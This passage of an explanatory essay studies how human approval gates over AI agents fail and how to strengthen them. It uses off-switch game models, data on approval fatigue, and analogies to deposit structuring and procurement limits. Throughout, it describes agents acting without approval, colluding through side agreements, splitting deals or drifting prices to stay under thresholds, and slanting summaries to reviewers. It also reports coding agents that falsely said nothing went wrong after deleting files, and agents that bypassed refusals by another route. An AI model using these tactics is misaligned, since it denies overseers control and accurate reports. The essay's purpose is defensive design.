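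The incentive to wait can be very small. In the case where the agent waits, waiting is worth about $402.70, only $2.70 more than acting. The model assumes that asking the manager costs nothing, but if asking her delayed the truck and cost $5, the agent would do better to act. For a contract with the same spread but an expected value of zero, waiting is worth about $103 more than acting. The agent therefore has much less reason to ask about contracts it expects to be good than about those it can't judge.

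Greater ability can weaken the incentive too. If the agent learns to predict the manager's wishes twice as precisely, the standard deviation halves and the threshold falls to a quarter, in this case from $450 to $112.50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Designers can't solve this by making agents as uncertain as possible, because an agent that has no idea what people want isn't much use. *The Veto Variable* (2026), citing work by Ryan Carey, notes that an agent with the wrong model of the human may refuse to defer even within this framework.

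An agent may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that helps to delete files. The agent knows whether a piece of code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely.

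| Operating system | Old-version code | New-version code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on the new version and refuse on the old one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs the old-version code without asking and asks only about the new-version code, the average rises to 7/4. So even an agent that shares a perfectly rational user's goals sometimes does better by not asking.

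Garber and colleagues show that the user can safely make every decision if the agent can tell her everything it has seen. A complete report should therefore help the freight manager, but one that adds only some of the missing information may not, because in some of their examples limited communication made the agent defer less.

### Two agents that would each wait alone

Waiting can put an agent at a disadvantage when a second agent is involved, even if both would ask when working alone. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act, wait for its government, or switch off. Each cell in the table gives the first system's payoff, then the second's.

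| First system | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **Switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it does better by waiting. But there are two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices where neither system can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both wait and get 6 each. In the other, both act and get 3 each. If each system will either act or wait, waiting is better as long as the chance that the other acts is below two thirds. A system might act against its government's wishes simply because it expects its counterpart to do so.

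Agrawal and colleagues offer this table only as an illustration, because the two countries have different payoffs. In their main model, both agents share the human's payoff but may have different beliefs about it. The agents still defer to the human if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. For example, if two agents arrange freight for separate warehouses with separate trucks, the manager can decide on each contract separately. Whatever the second agent does adds the same amount to the first agent's payoff whether the first acts, waits or switches off, so it cannot change which of those is best. The result holds for any number of agents.

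It can fail when the contracts affect each other. If the second agent is going to act, the first should consider its marginal contribution, which is the value of both actions together minus the value of the second agent's action alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the first agent waits exactly when this difference meets the single-agent condition.

Let the variance and *β* both be 1, so that an agent waits when its expected value lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 from its contract will wait. Suppose that the two contracts together bring an extra 0.15, perhaps because the loads can share a truck. If the other agent acts, the first agent's marginal contribution is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, which is above 0.5, so it acts without asking. If the other agent is in the same position, it is an equilibrium for both to act without approval.

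The published version of the paper gives an example in which the only equilibrium in pure strategies (those without random choices) involves launching without permission. Two agents run advertising campaigns for the same firm. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, and if both run, the firm splits its budget between them. Each agent would ask permission if it were alone. But if it waits, the manager can run only the other campaign, which it expects to do harm, so it launches first to prevent that. One agent then expects −0.10 and the other 0.10, though both would expect about 0.4 if they both asked. Neither agent is being selfish, since both want the firm to make money.

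Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the additive result is "knife-edge", because small departures from additivity can break it. That is true of agents near the threshold, but an agent that expects 0.2 would still wait after any upward shift of up to 0.3. One remedy the researchers suggest is to separate agents' tasks so that their effects nearly add up. This can therefore help when agents are far enough from the threshold.

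### Taking away the advantage of acting first

Agents in these examples skip the human because acting first gets them something they would lose by waiting. A designer can remove that advantage by making unapproved agreements void for both sides. If an unapproved action in the table above had no effect, a system that acted would get 0, the same as if it had switched off. Waiting would get it at least 5, so the only remaining equilibrium would be the one in which both wait.

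For the freight companies, this means that an agent cannot claim the last truck by signing before its manager has looked at the contract. The rule should apply to both companies, because if only one is bound before approval, the other can wait to see how prices move. Suppose the retailer can leave a $1,000 contract unsigned for a week while the carrier has to keep a truck available. If the market price rises to $1,100, the retailer signs, and if it falls to $900, the retailer walks away. To limit this, the carrier could reserve the truck for only an hour after a manager receives the draft. Speed would still help, but the advantage would go to the agent that asks its manager first.

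Treating an unapproved agreement as void prevents an action only when somebody else has to recognise that action before it takes effect. A court can refuse to enforce a contract and a bank can refuse to pay, but neither can reverse a cyberattack or restore a deleted file that has no backup. The undersea cables would need a technical lock that blocks the action until a person releases it.

Agrawal and colleagues model a single human principal and expect the problem to be harder with several. Their agents move at the same time without communicating. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) presents an earlier model that includes agents unsure whether their interests conflict. In some cases, an agent became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational, which suggests that deference is hard to predict from intuition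 alone.

### When agents do not share the human's payoff

The off-switch argument works because the agent aims to do what the human wants. The freight agents' side agreement adds 2 to each agent's score per contract. If the manager would approve such a contract with probability *q*, waiting for her approval is worth 2*q* to her agent, and acting without it is worth 2. Uncertainty about what she wants gives the agent no reason to ask, because its score doesn't depend on her wishes.

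If unapproved contracts are void, acting is worth nothing and waiting is still worth 2*q*, so the agent asks even though it doesn't care about her interests. External enforcement can therefore replace goodwill in getting the agent to ask. But the agent also benefits from anything that makes approval more likely, including a misleading summary or a reviewer who has stopped reading.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference into the agent's objective, so that deference does not depend on uncertainty. This would help if developers could reliably train that objective into an agent, but a principal who doubts the agent's goals has the same reason to doubt that the training worked.

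An approval gate with outside enforcement works well against unintended evasion, because an agent that fails to ask for approval, whatever the reason, gets no contract. The gate doesn't catch drift in matters that never reach it. A freight agent can let a heavy load pass or leave a penalty unclaimed without anyone signing anything. The companies can change the default so that late penalties fall due automatically unless a person waives them. The agents can then keep their side agreement only by requesting a waiver, which a manager can refuse. The companies still have to decide which waivers are large enough to need a manager's approval.

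When agents evade approval out of self-interest, the counterparty's agent can't be relied on to refuse unsigned agreements, because it gains from them too. Someone outside the pair, such as a bank or a court, has to check for approval. Even then, making unsigned agreements void stops only those that need enforcement. The freight agents' tacit arrangement would survive because it relies on future favours rather than legal enforcement.

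Like the scale at the carrier's depot, the approval gate still works when all the agents try to evade it together, as long as the check runs in fixed code and a person keeps the signing key. This is why AP2's requirements for the trusted surface and for validation are sensible. The safeguard fails if agents can alter the code or use the key. It also fails if the manager relies on a copy of the same agent to tell her what the contract contains, because her signature will be genuine but she will know only what the agents chose to tell her.

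## Approval fatigue in human reviewers

An approval gate protects the retailer only if the manager reads what she signs. That is easy when her agent brings her one contract a day. If it brings 200, all in the same layout and nearly all harmless, she may soon approve them by reflex. Approval fatigue is this decline in scrutiny when a person has too much to approve. An agent can cause it just by working faster and sending more requests, so it can defeat an approval gate even at the level of unintended evasion.

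Hospitals had a similar problem with software that interrupts clinicians with warnings and reminders. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) notes that people blame "alert fatigue" for clinicians' high rate of overriding these messages, although the concept lacks a clear definition. The paper distinguishes cognitive overload, caused by the amount and difficulty of the work, from desensitisation, caused by seeing the same alert repeatedly.

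Three causes lead reviewers to approve AI agents' requests quickly: habituation to repeated prompts, poor detection of rare faults, and prompts that contain too little information to judge. Each cause needs a different remedy.

### Why reviewers miss bad requests

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person has seen many times. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on computer warnings, describes a study in which the time people attended to a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes a matching decline in the brain's response. Some habituation is efficient, since nobody needs 15 seconds to recognise a familiar message. It becomes dangerous when requests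 look alike and differ only in one important line, such as the declared weight on a freight contract.

People also miss things because those things are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity alone raises miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more across many studies, and that radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. The main reason is that people want more evidence before they report a rare target, even though they can still tell it from a harmless object.

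Signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, shows when a high threshold is a mistake. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *F* the cost of refusing a harmless request and *M* the cost of approving a harmful one. The reviewer also has some evidence, which would be more likely to appear with a harmful request than with a harmless one by some factor. To keep the expected cost of her mistakes as low as possible, she should refuse when that factor is greater than

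((1 − *h*) / *h*) × (*F* / *M*).

Suppose that one freight contract in 40 is harmful, that refusing a good one costs $20 in delay, and that approving a bad one costs $1,000. The threshold is 39 × 0.02 = 0.78, so the manager should refuse even some contracts whose evidence slightly suggests they are harmless. If both mistakes seem equally bad to her, the threshold is 39 and she will approve almost everything. This can easily happen because she hears complaints about every delayed truck, while the damage from a bad contract may appear months later or never.

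Some prompts are too hard for even a fresh and suspicious reviewer to judge. A coding agent may ask permission to run a one-line command that starts a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Sending fewer such prompts doesn't make each one easier to judge.

### Evidence from people who supervise agents

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands and change files on a user's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports in which such agents damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to such harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some reports in both groups. People tend to post about failures, so the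 figures cannot show how often prompts prevent damage. But they suggest that tired users often switch prompts off instead of reading them. A freight manager does the same if she ticks a box to accept every future contract with one carrier, which turns her approval gate into advance authority.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The catch rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, is more informative.

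Anthropic measured the catch rate with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is consistent with habituation during the session, but habituation explains only a small part of the failure, because even testers who had just started approved about five in six dangerous commands. They may already have been in the habit of approving commands. They also had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because the test environment contained none of their own projects.

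In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. Another decided only on the 10 that an AI model had flagged. The rest wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

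The group that wrote its own rules had the weakest protection, blocking 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% when people decided on everything and 54% when a model chose what to show them. Participants in this group had picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, accounting for 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

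An approval in this experiment was not necessarily an oversight, since some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. Yan compared whole designs, so the results can't show why people who had written rules approved more. They are evidence against the idea that fewer prompts automatically bring more care, because the people who decided on every action answered 18 prompts each and blocked the most overreach, while the rule writers answered 10.9 on average and blocked the least.

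Even so, Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. The experiments differ in many ways, several of which correspond to the causes of approval fatigue. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and each prompt named the data, recipient or amount in plain language.

Software practitioners describe their own habits a little more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a fast assistant. Given how Anthropic's testers performed,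 the 48% figure is probably too high.

### One hour of review

In a hypothetical hour, the freight manager's agent sends her 200 requests, 5 of them harmful. If she looks at all 200, she has 18 seconds for each. Suppose that at this speed she catches 15% of the harmful ones, close to the rate among Anthropic's testers. If she looks at only 10, the other 190 go through without her review, but she has six minutes for each one she checks. Suppose that she then catches 80% of the harmful ones she sees.

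| What the manager reviews | Harmful requests she sees | Catch rate | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, for 18 seconds each | 5 | 15% | 0.75 |
| 10 from a selector that finds 80% of harmful requests | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 10 from a selector that finds 10% of harmful requests | 0.5 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 10 drawn at random | 0.25 | 80% | 0.2 |

With a good selector, she catches more than four times as many harmful requests in the same hour. The selector has to find more than 0.15 / 0.80, or about 19%, of the harmful requests to do better than skimming everything.

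A good selector also makes harmful requests a larger share of what she reviews, four in ten compared with one in 40 before. Research on visual search suggests that she should therefore miss fewer of them, but Yan's results are a reason not to rely on this. Seven of the 10 actions that the model flagged were overreach, compared with 7 of 18 when people saw everything, yet people blocked slightly fewer of the overreaching actions.

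Selection also lets the agents get a harmful contract through by keeping it out of the manager's ten. Agents that learn what the selector looks for could move it from the second row of the table to the third, where the manager does worse than if she had skimmed. If the selector is a copy of the negotiating agent, united evasion defeats it without any learning. The selector should therefore run on a different model, outside the agents' control.

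Auto mode in Claude Code is one such selector. An AI classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user, blocks some, and returns control to the user after repeated blocks. In the experiment with paid testers, it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point.

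The classifier does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17%. In those misses, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It also missed 12% of the attacks that the safety organisation Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The task might be harder for a selector for freight contracts, because a collusive contract can look like ordinary business.

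The manager can guard against a bad selector by choosing some requests at random. Suppose she takes eight from the selector and draws two at random from the remaining 192. She then has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful request that the selector missed, and about a 0.8% chance overall of catching it. This is almost no protection against a single bad contract. But if the agents slip in one every day, she has about an 88% chance of catching at least one over 250 working days.

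### Asking less often and showing more

An agent can continue without waiting for an answer to some requests if someone can still reverse the result. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes for the user to review together. It shows which files changed, so the user doesn't have to infer this from the commands. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it themselves. In the other 3, the changes stayed on hold for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions.

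Freight contracts suit this kind of batching because an unsigned draft has no effect. If the manager reviews a day's drafts together, she may notice that 30 of them waive the same penalty, which would be hard to see in 30 separate prompts. But a long list with one "approve all" button brings back the original problem, and she may lose a truck by waiting until the end of the day.

Batching doesn't work for actions that can't be undone. An agent can't unread a password, so YoloFS still interrupts the user before an agent opens sensitive files. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user could undo an action, and how. A prompt for a freight contract might show the cancellation deadline and fee. Of their respondents, 77% said they already look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

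Another option is to ask for approval of a plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users can readily say whether a plan is what they wanted. They may reject one simply to improve it, so the figures don't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans. Approving a plan also authorizes actions in advance. A manager who approves "renew the winter contracts on current terms" hasn't seen the contracts, so fixed code should compare each one with the plan and send back any that differ.

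Refusals need as much care as approvals. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A prompt could therefore let the manager choose between "no waiver for this truck" and "no waivers at all". A system that learned from a tired manager's clicks would learn to approve everything, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference.

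### Testing the reviewer

A company can use its approval logs to check whether reviewers are assessing requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes classifying agents on this basis. An agent's actions count as human-approved only if reviewers take time over its requests, sometimes edit them and sometimes refuse them. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent belongs in a more autonomous class, even if its settings require approval.

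Response times, edit rates and refusal rates are easy to collect, and a typical time of two seconds for a four-page contract is strong evidence that the manager isn't reading it. A long response time is weaker evidence of careful review, because she may have left the window open while doing something else. A low refusal rate may only mean that the agent is good at its job. The company should also withhold these records from the agents, which could use them to learn when she is least attentive.

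Planted test requests measure the catch rate directly. Many countries require such tests in airport security, where Threat Image Projection adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted items also improve performance. The 102 participants searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 test displays with feedback improved detection in the ordinary displays, whether the tests came together or at intervals. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

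However, the tests have to resemble the problems reviewers need to catch. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the tests. Practice spotting inflated prices may therefore do little to help a manager notice a missing penalty clause.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of attempts to help people find rare targets. Of these, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

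A few tests give only a rough measure. If the manager catches 3 of 20 planted contracts in a month, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The company also has to make sure a planted contract has no effect if she approves it.

### Who writes the summary

Nobody can read a four-page contract in 18 seconds, so a busy manager will rely on a summary. If the agent that negotiated the contract also writes the summary, it largely controls what she notices. The agent can open with the low price, mention a waived penalty only in the last line and call the terms "standard" without stating anything false.

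The agent may also be wrong about what it has done. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the damage, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% gave a false account. One agent erased a file and immediately afterward stated that no problems had occurred.

Anthropic's engineers hid Claude's explanations from the classifier in auto mode so that Claude could not talk it into a bad decision. The classifier reads only the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. When the engineers also let it read Claude's explanations and tool outputs, it got worse at catching actions that went too far, and a tired human reviewer may be just as easy to persuade.

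Fixed code should therefore write the basic summary from the contract itself and from records the agents cannot alter. It can list the price, every change from the previous contract, the deadline for cancelling, and the penalties due and claimed so far that month. If the warehouse gate recorded 14 late trucks and the agent claimed no penalties, the manager would have a clue to a side agreement that no contract mentions. The negotiating agent can still add its reasons, but only below the facts and under its own name.

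Fixed code can't explain an unusual clause. The manager could ask a second AI system to explain it, preferably one that runs on a different model and gains nothing from her approval, although agents that summarise for people can be captured too. If she has no such system, a contract with an unusual clause should be one of the ten that get six minutes of her time.

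## Agents that stay below the approval threshold

A manager can't read every contract, so her company needs an approval threshold, a rule for which actions require a person's approval and which an agent may take alone. Even if she is well rested and has a good summary, she can judge only the contracts sent to her for approval.

The retailer could set its threshold by value, requiring approval for any contract above $1,000, or by reversibility, requiring approval for contracts it can't cancel for free. A novelty threshold would require approval for contracts whose terms differ from earlier ones, and a counterparty threshold would require it for the first contract with any new carrier. Each rule authorizes the agent in advance to handle whatever falls below the threshold. Threshold evasion means arranging actions so that none is large or unusual enough to need approval.

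An agent can stay below an approval threshold by splitting a large commitment into several small ones. Another method is gradual drift, in which each action differs only slightly from the one before. If the manager sees a contract only when its price is more than 5% above the previous one, twelve successive increases of 2% would take a $700 rate to about $888 without her seeing any of them. A third method is favourable classification, which puts an action into a category with lighter rules, for example by calling a new contract a renewal.

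Agents can do all of this without intending to. An agent trained to close contracts quickly may learn that small ones close sooner. People have faced similar limits for decades, and there is good evidence of how they respond.

### Bank deposits under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FinCEN. A customer who wants to avoid a report can split a large deposit into smaller ones. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, added in 1986, makes splitting deposits for this purpose a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

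A law that depends on a person's purpose is a poor fit for an agent that picked up a habit in training. Treasury's requirement that banks add up related transactions fits better. It began in 1987, according to the GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress. The current rule, in the eCFR's *Aggregation*, treats several cash transactions as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. The rule combines transactions from all the bank's domestic branches and applies regardless of the customer's motive.

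It is hard to tell how well these rules work, because successful splitting leaves no report to count. The reporting burden is easier to measure. GAO found that financial institutions filed about 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Treasury has not raised the $10,000 limit since 1972. If the limit had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and annual filings since 2014 would have been at least 90% lower.

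A lower limit leaves less room for splitting but produces more reports than anyone reads. FinCEN has still lowered the limit where it sees a high risk. In September 2026, it renewed an order that makes certain money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses near the Mexican border report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, FinCEN also encouraged them to report transactions that look structured to stay under $1,000, apparently because it expects some people to evade the lower limit too.

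### Public contracts just below the limit

Public procurement gives better measurements because contracts just below a limit leave a record. In July 2006, a Czech reform let public bodies invite at least five firms they chose, instead of holding an open competition, for contracts below certain values. For construction, the limit was 20 million Czech crowns (CZK), or about $1 million.

In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) compared contract values before and after the reform. The version in Palguta's dissertation, *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules* (2016), covers more than 45,000 contracts. The number of contracts in the narrow band just under the limit rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. The comparison with earlier years matters because officials like round numbers, so contract values cluster somewhat even without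 a limit.

The limit applied to the contract value that officials estimated before any firm had bid. Palguta and Pertold suggest that contracts for goods clustered less just below the limit because comparison prices for goods are easier to find. This is a good reason not to let an agent estimate the value that decides whether its contract needs approval.

The reform also roughly tripled the probability that a contract just below the construction limit went to a firm with anonymous owners. Those firms charged about 9 percentage points more, relative to the estimate, than firms with traceable owners. The data contained no measure of quality, so some of the extra money may have bought better work.

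Italian officials also kept contracts below limits, but with better results. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) studied 35,100 public works from 2000 to 2005 and found 88% more contracts than expected just under a €200,000 limit and 124% more just under a €300,000 limit. The excess came from ministries and the national road authority, whose leaders the government appoints, and not from elected municipalities and provinces. The manipulation shortened the works, reduced delays and cost overruns, and steered contracts towards firms at less risk of financial default. Coviello and colleagues conclude that the officials were mainly getting around excessively strict rules to obtain better work.

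A cluster of contracts just below a limit is therefore good evidence that agents are avoiding approval, but it is only weak evidence of harm. If the retailer finds many contracts at $950, it should read some of them before deciding that its agents are colluding, because the limit may just be too low for ordinary business.

Changing the limit tends to move the problem. In 2006, Italy lowered its limit from €300,000 to €100,000. The probability that an appointed body's contract fell just under the old limit dropped by 54%, but delays on such contracts rose by about 92%. The Czech government cut its construction limit from CZK 20 million to 10 million in 2012. *Discretion and Political Favoritism* (Celis, Titl and Schotanus, 2024) estimates that contracts for politically connected firms then rose by 55% just under the new limit and fell by 14% just under the old one.

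Clustering shrank when the government raised the limit to CZK 50 million in 2016, but this was a limited success. The average contract in the data was worth about CZK 19 million, so most officials no longer had a limit to evade.

### When approvals become authority

Designers of AI agents now recommend gates with several tiers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate in which fixed rules first block forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and everything else goes to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Huang and Zhou recognise that actions can be "individually safe but collectively dangerous", and add outer limits such as budget caps.

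Somebody still has to decide which actions the gate should allow without asking. One option is to stop asking about any type of action the user always approves. This removes the prompts that seem least useful and saves the user's attention for the rest. Some systems already offer a version of this as an "always allow" button.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial use. They warn that each "always allow" click widens what an agent may do, and that no principled mechanism narrows it again.

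A record of approvals is also poor evidence that a type of action is safe, because it depends so much on the reviewer. Suppose that 2% of contract renewals are harmful and that the manager never refuses a harmless one. If she catches 80% of the harmful ones, the chance that she approves 50 renewals in a row is

(1 − 0.02 × 0.80)⁵⁰ ≈ 45%.

If a tired manager catches only 15% of harmful renewals, the chance of fifty straight approvals is 86%, compared with 100% if no renewals were harmful. Fifty straight approvals from her are therefore weak evidence that a category is safe. Reviewers who miss the most harmful renewals also grant new authority fastest.

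Agents that understand the rule can also earn the authority deliberately. They can bring the manager harmless renewals until she stops reviewing them, and then classify other contracts as renewals.

Bank regulators are considering a similar use of track records. Treasury may take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). This is more reasonable for a customer of twenty years than for an AI agent, because the agent's developer may have replaced the underlying model last week, leaving the new model with a reputation based on the old one's behavior.

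The retailer can still use past approvals to find candidates for lighter review. But a person should grant the permission explicitly, for a named carrier and fixed terms, with a maximum total and an expiry date. The permission should also lapse when the agent's model changes.

### Caps and random review

With a limit of $1,000 per deal, twelve deals of $950 can commit the retailer to $11,400 without anyone reviewing them. A rolling cap per counterparty prevents this by limiting the total the retailer can commit to one carrier over a recent period without approval. If the cap is $3,000 in any 30 days, the first three deals bring the total to $2,850. The fourth would raise it to $3,800, so it needs approval.

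The period has to roll forward each day. If the total restarted on the first of each month, the agents could make one burst of deals just before that date and another just after it. A rolling cap still limits only the pace, so at three deals every 30 days, the agents could finish all twelve in about 90 days. A second cap of $10,000 a year would stop the eleventh deal.

To catch drift, fixed code can compare each price with the last one a person approved. The 2% increases described earlier would then trigger the 5% rule at the third contract. To guard against favourable classification, the code should calculate the value from the contract itself, including fees and optional extensions, and later check that value against what the retailer actually paid.

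Caps can also cover waivers. Once late penalties apply by default, each waiver has a dollar value that the code can add up. Suppose agents may waive $60 penalties without approval, up to a total of $300 per carrier in any 30 days. A sixth waiver for the same carrier within 30 days would then go to a manager.

Randomly reviewing deals that fall below all these limits adds some protection. If a person reads a random 5% of the retailer's small deals, the chance of reviewing at least one of *n* deals is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

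| How the agents divide $11,400 | Stopped by the $1,000 limit? | Chance that random review picks at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 deal of $11,400 | Yes | Not needed |
| 12 deals of $950 | No | 46% |
| 24 deals of $475 | No | 71% |
| 60 deals of $190 | No | 95% |

Under random review, splitting a commitment into more pieces raises the chance that at least one will be checked. Agents still do better with twelve small deals than with one large deal that is certain to be held for approval, so random review supplements the cap. For 200 small deals, it means ten reviews, which take only about an hour of the manager's time.

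The manager also has to recognise the problem. With a catch rate of 80%, the 46% falls to 39%, and with a catch rate of 15% it falls to about 9%. To help her, the review screen should show every recent deal with the same carrier.

### Keeping totals across agents

A cap on each agent does little if the retailer has twelve agents. Each could make one $950 deal with the same carrier without knowing about the others, and no agent's own total would look unusual.

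FinCEN's 2003 ruling *Currency Transaction Reporting* dealt with a human version of this. A customer gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents (outlets) of a money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both, so it had to report the $14,000.

That duty depended on what the company knew. A retailer whose departments keep separate books may never connect the twelve deals. The retailer needs one ledger that records every deal before it becomes binding, keeps a total for each carrier across all agents, and blocks any deal that would exceed the cap. The ledger should also keep a total for each agent, which would reveal an agent that spreads many small deals across many carriers.

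Totals that combine too much also cause problems. Some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large combined reports on unrelated parties were not useful. A single total for all the retailer's carriers might reach its cap by mid-morning every day, and the manager would soon approve the excess out of habit.

Totals are accurate only if each party is correctly identified. A carrier that trades under twelve names will appear in the ledger as twelve small customers. Banks face the same problem. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance for American bank examiners, requires specific details such as a driver's licence number and prohibits a bank from writing only "known customer" on a report.

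For AI agents, the ledger would have to tie each deal to a verified company and, ideally, to the people who own it. The Czech firms with anonymous owners show why ownership matters. An agent's name or account is not enough, because its operator can start another copy in seconds. The ledger can record these identities without showing them to the agents, so safeguards that rely on anonymity can still work.

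### Secret and random limits

Cumulative caps and random review both work against unintended evasion because neither depends on what the agents meant to do. A simple limit per deal does not work against such evasion, and can even cause it by rewarding an agent that happens to keep its contracts small.

Keeping a fixed approval threshold secret only delays agents that try to stay below it. They can see which deals are held for approval and which go through, so they can gradually work out the limit. Agents that share their experience will learn it sooner.

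A random limit is harder to learn. Suppose fixed code draws a new limit for each deal, with every value between $500 and $1,500 equally likely. A $950 deal then stops 45% of the time, and the chance that all twelve get through is less than 0.1%. The agents gain little from knowing how the system works, as long as the code draws the limit after they have committed to the terms. If an agent withdraws a stopped deal and resubmits it, the code must keep the original limit.

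The random limit has two drawbacks. A $1,400 deal, which would always need approval under the fixed limit, now goes through without it one time in ten. Deals under $500 never need approval, so the retailer still needs the rolling cap and some random review below that level.

Self-interested agents may also weigh the chance of discovery against the gain. In the freight example, twelve contracts under the side agreement add 24 to each agent's score. Random review has a 39% chance of exposing them, so a penalty has to exceed about 62 for the plan to lose on average. This assumes that the agents respond to penalties, which two of the three models in Cahyono's code-checking experiment hardly did.

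Penalties are even weaker when agents evade the threshold together, since an agent may accept a loss for a shared goal. Caps on individual agents also fail, because copies can divide the deals among themselves without any risk of betrayal. A cap on the total across all agents still works if the agents cannot bypass the ledger, invent counterparties or set the values it records. Random review still works if the agents cannot influence which deals are selected and a person reads them. If another copy of the same model classifies the deals, the agents can keep them in the exempt category, and the total will never rise.

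Like the approval gate, these limits miss favours that involve no transaction, such as an overweight load that nobody queries. To detect these, the retailer and the carrier would need some other record of what passed between the two agents.

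## Channels between agents that people can inspect

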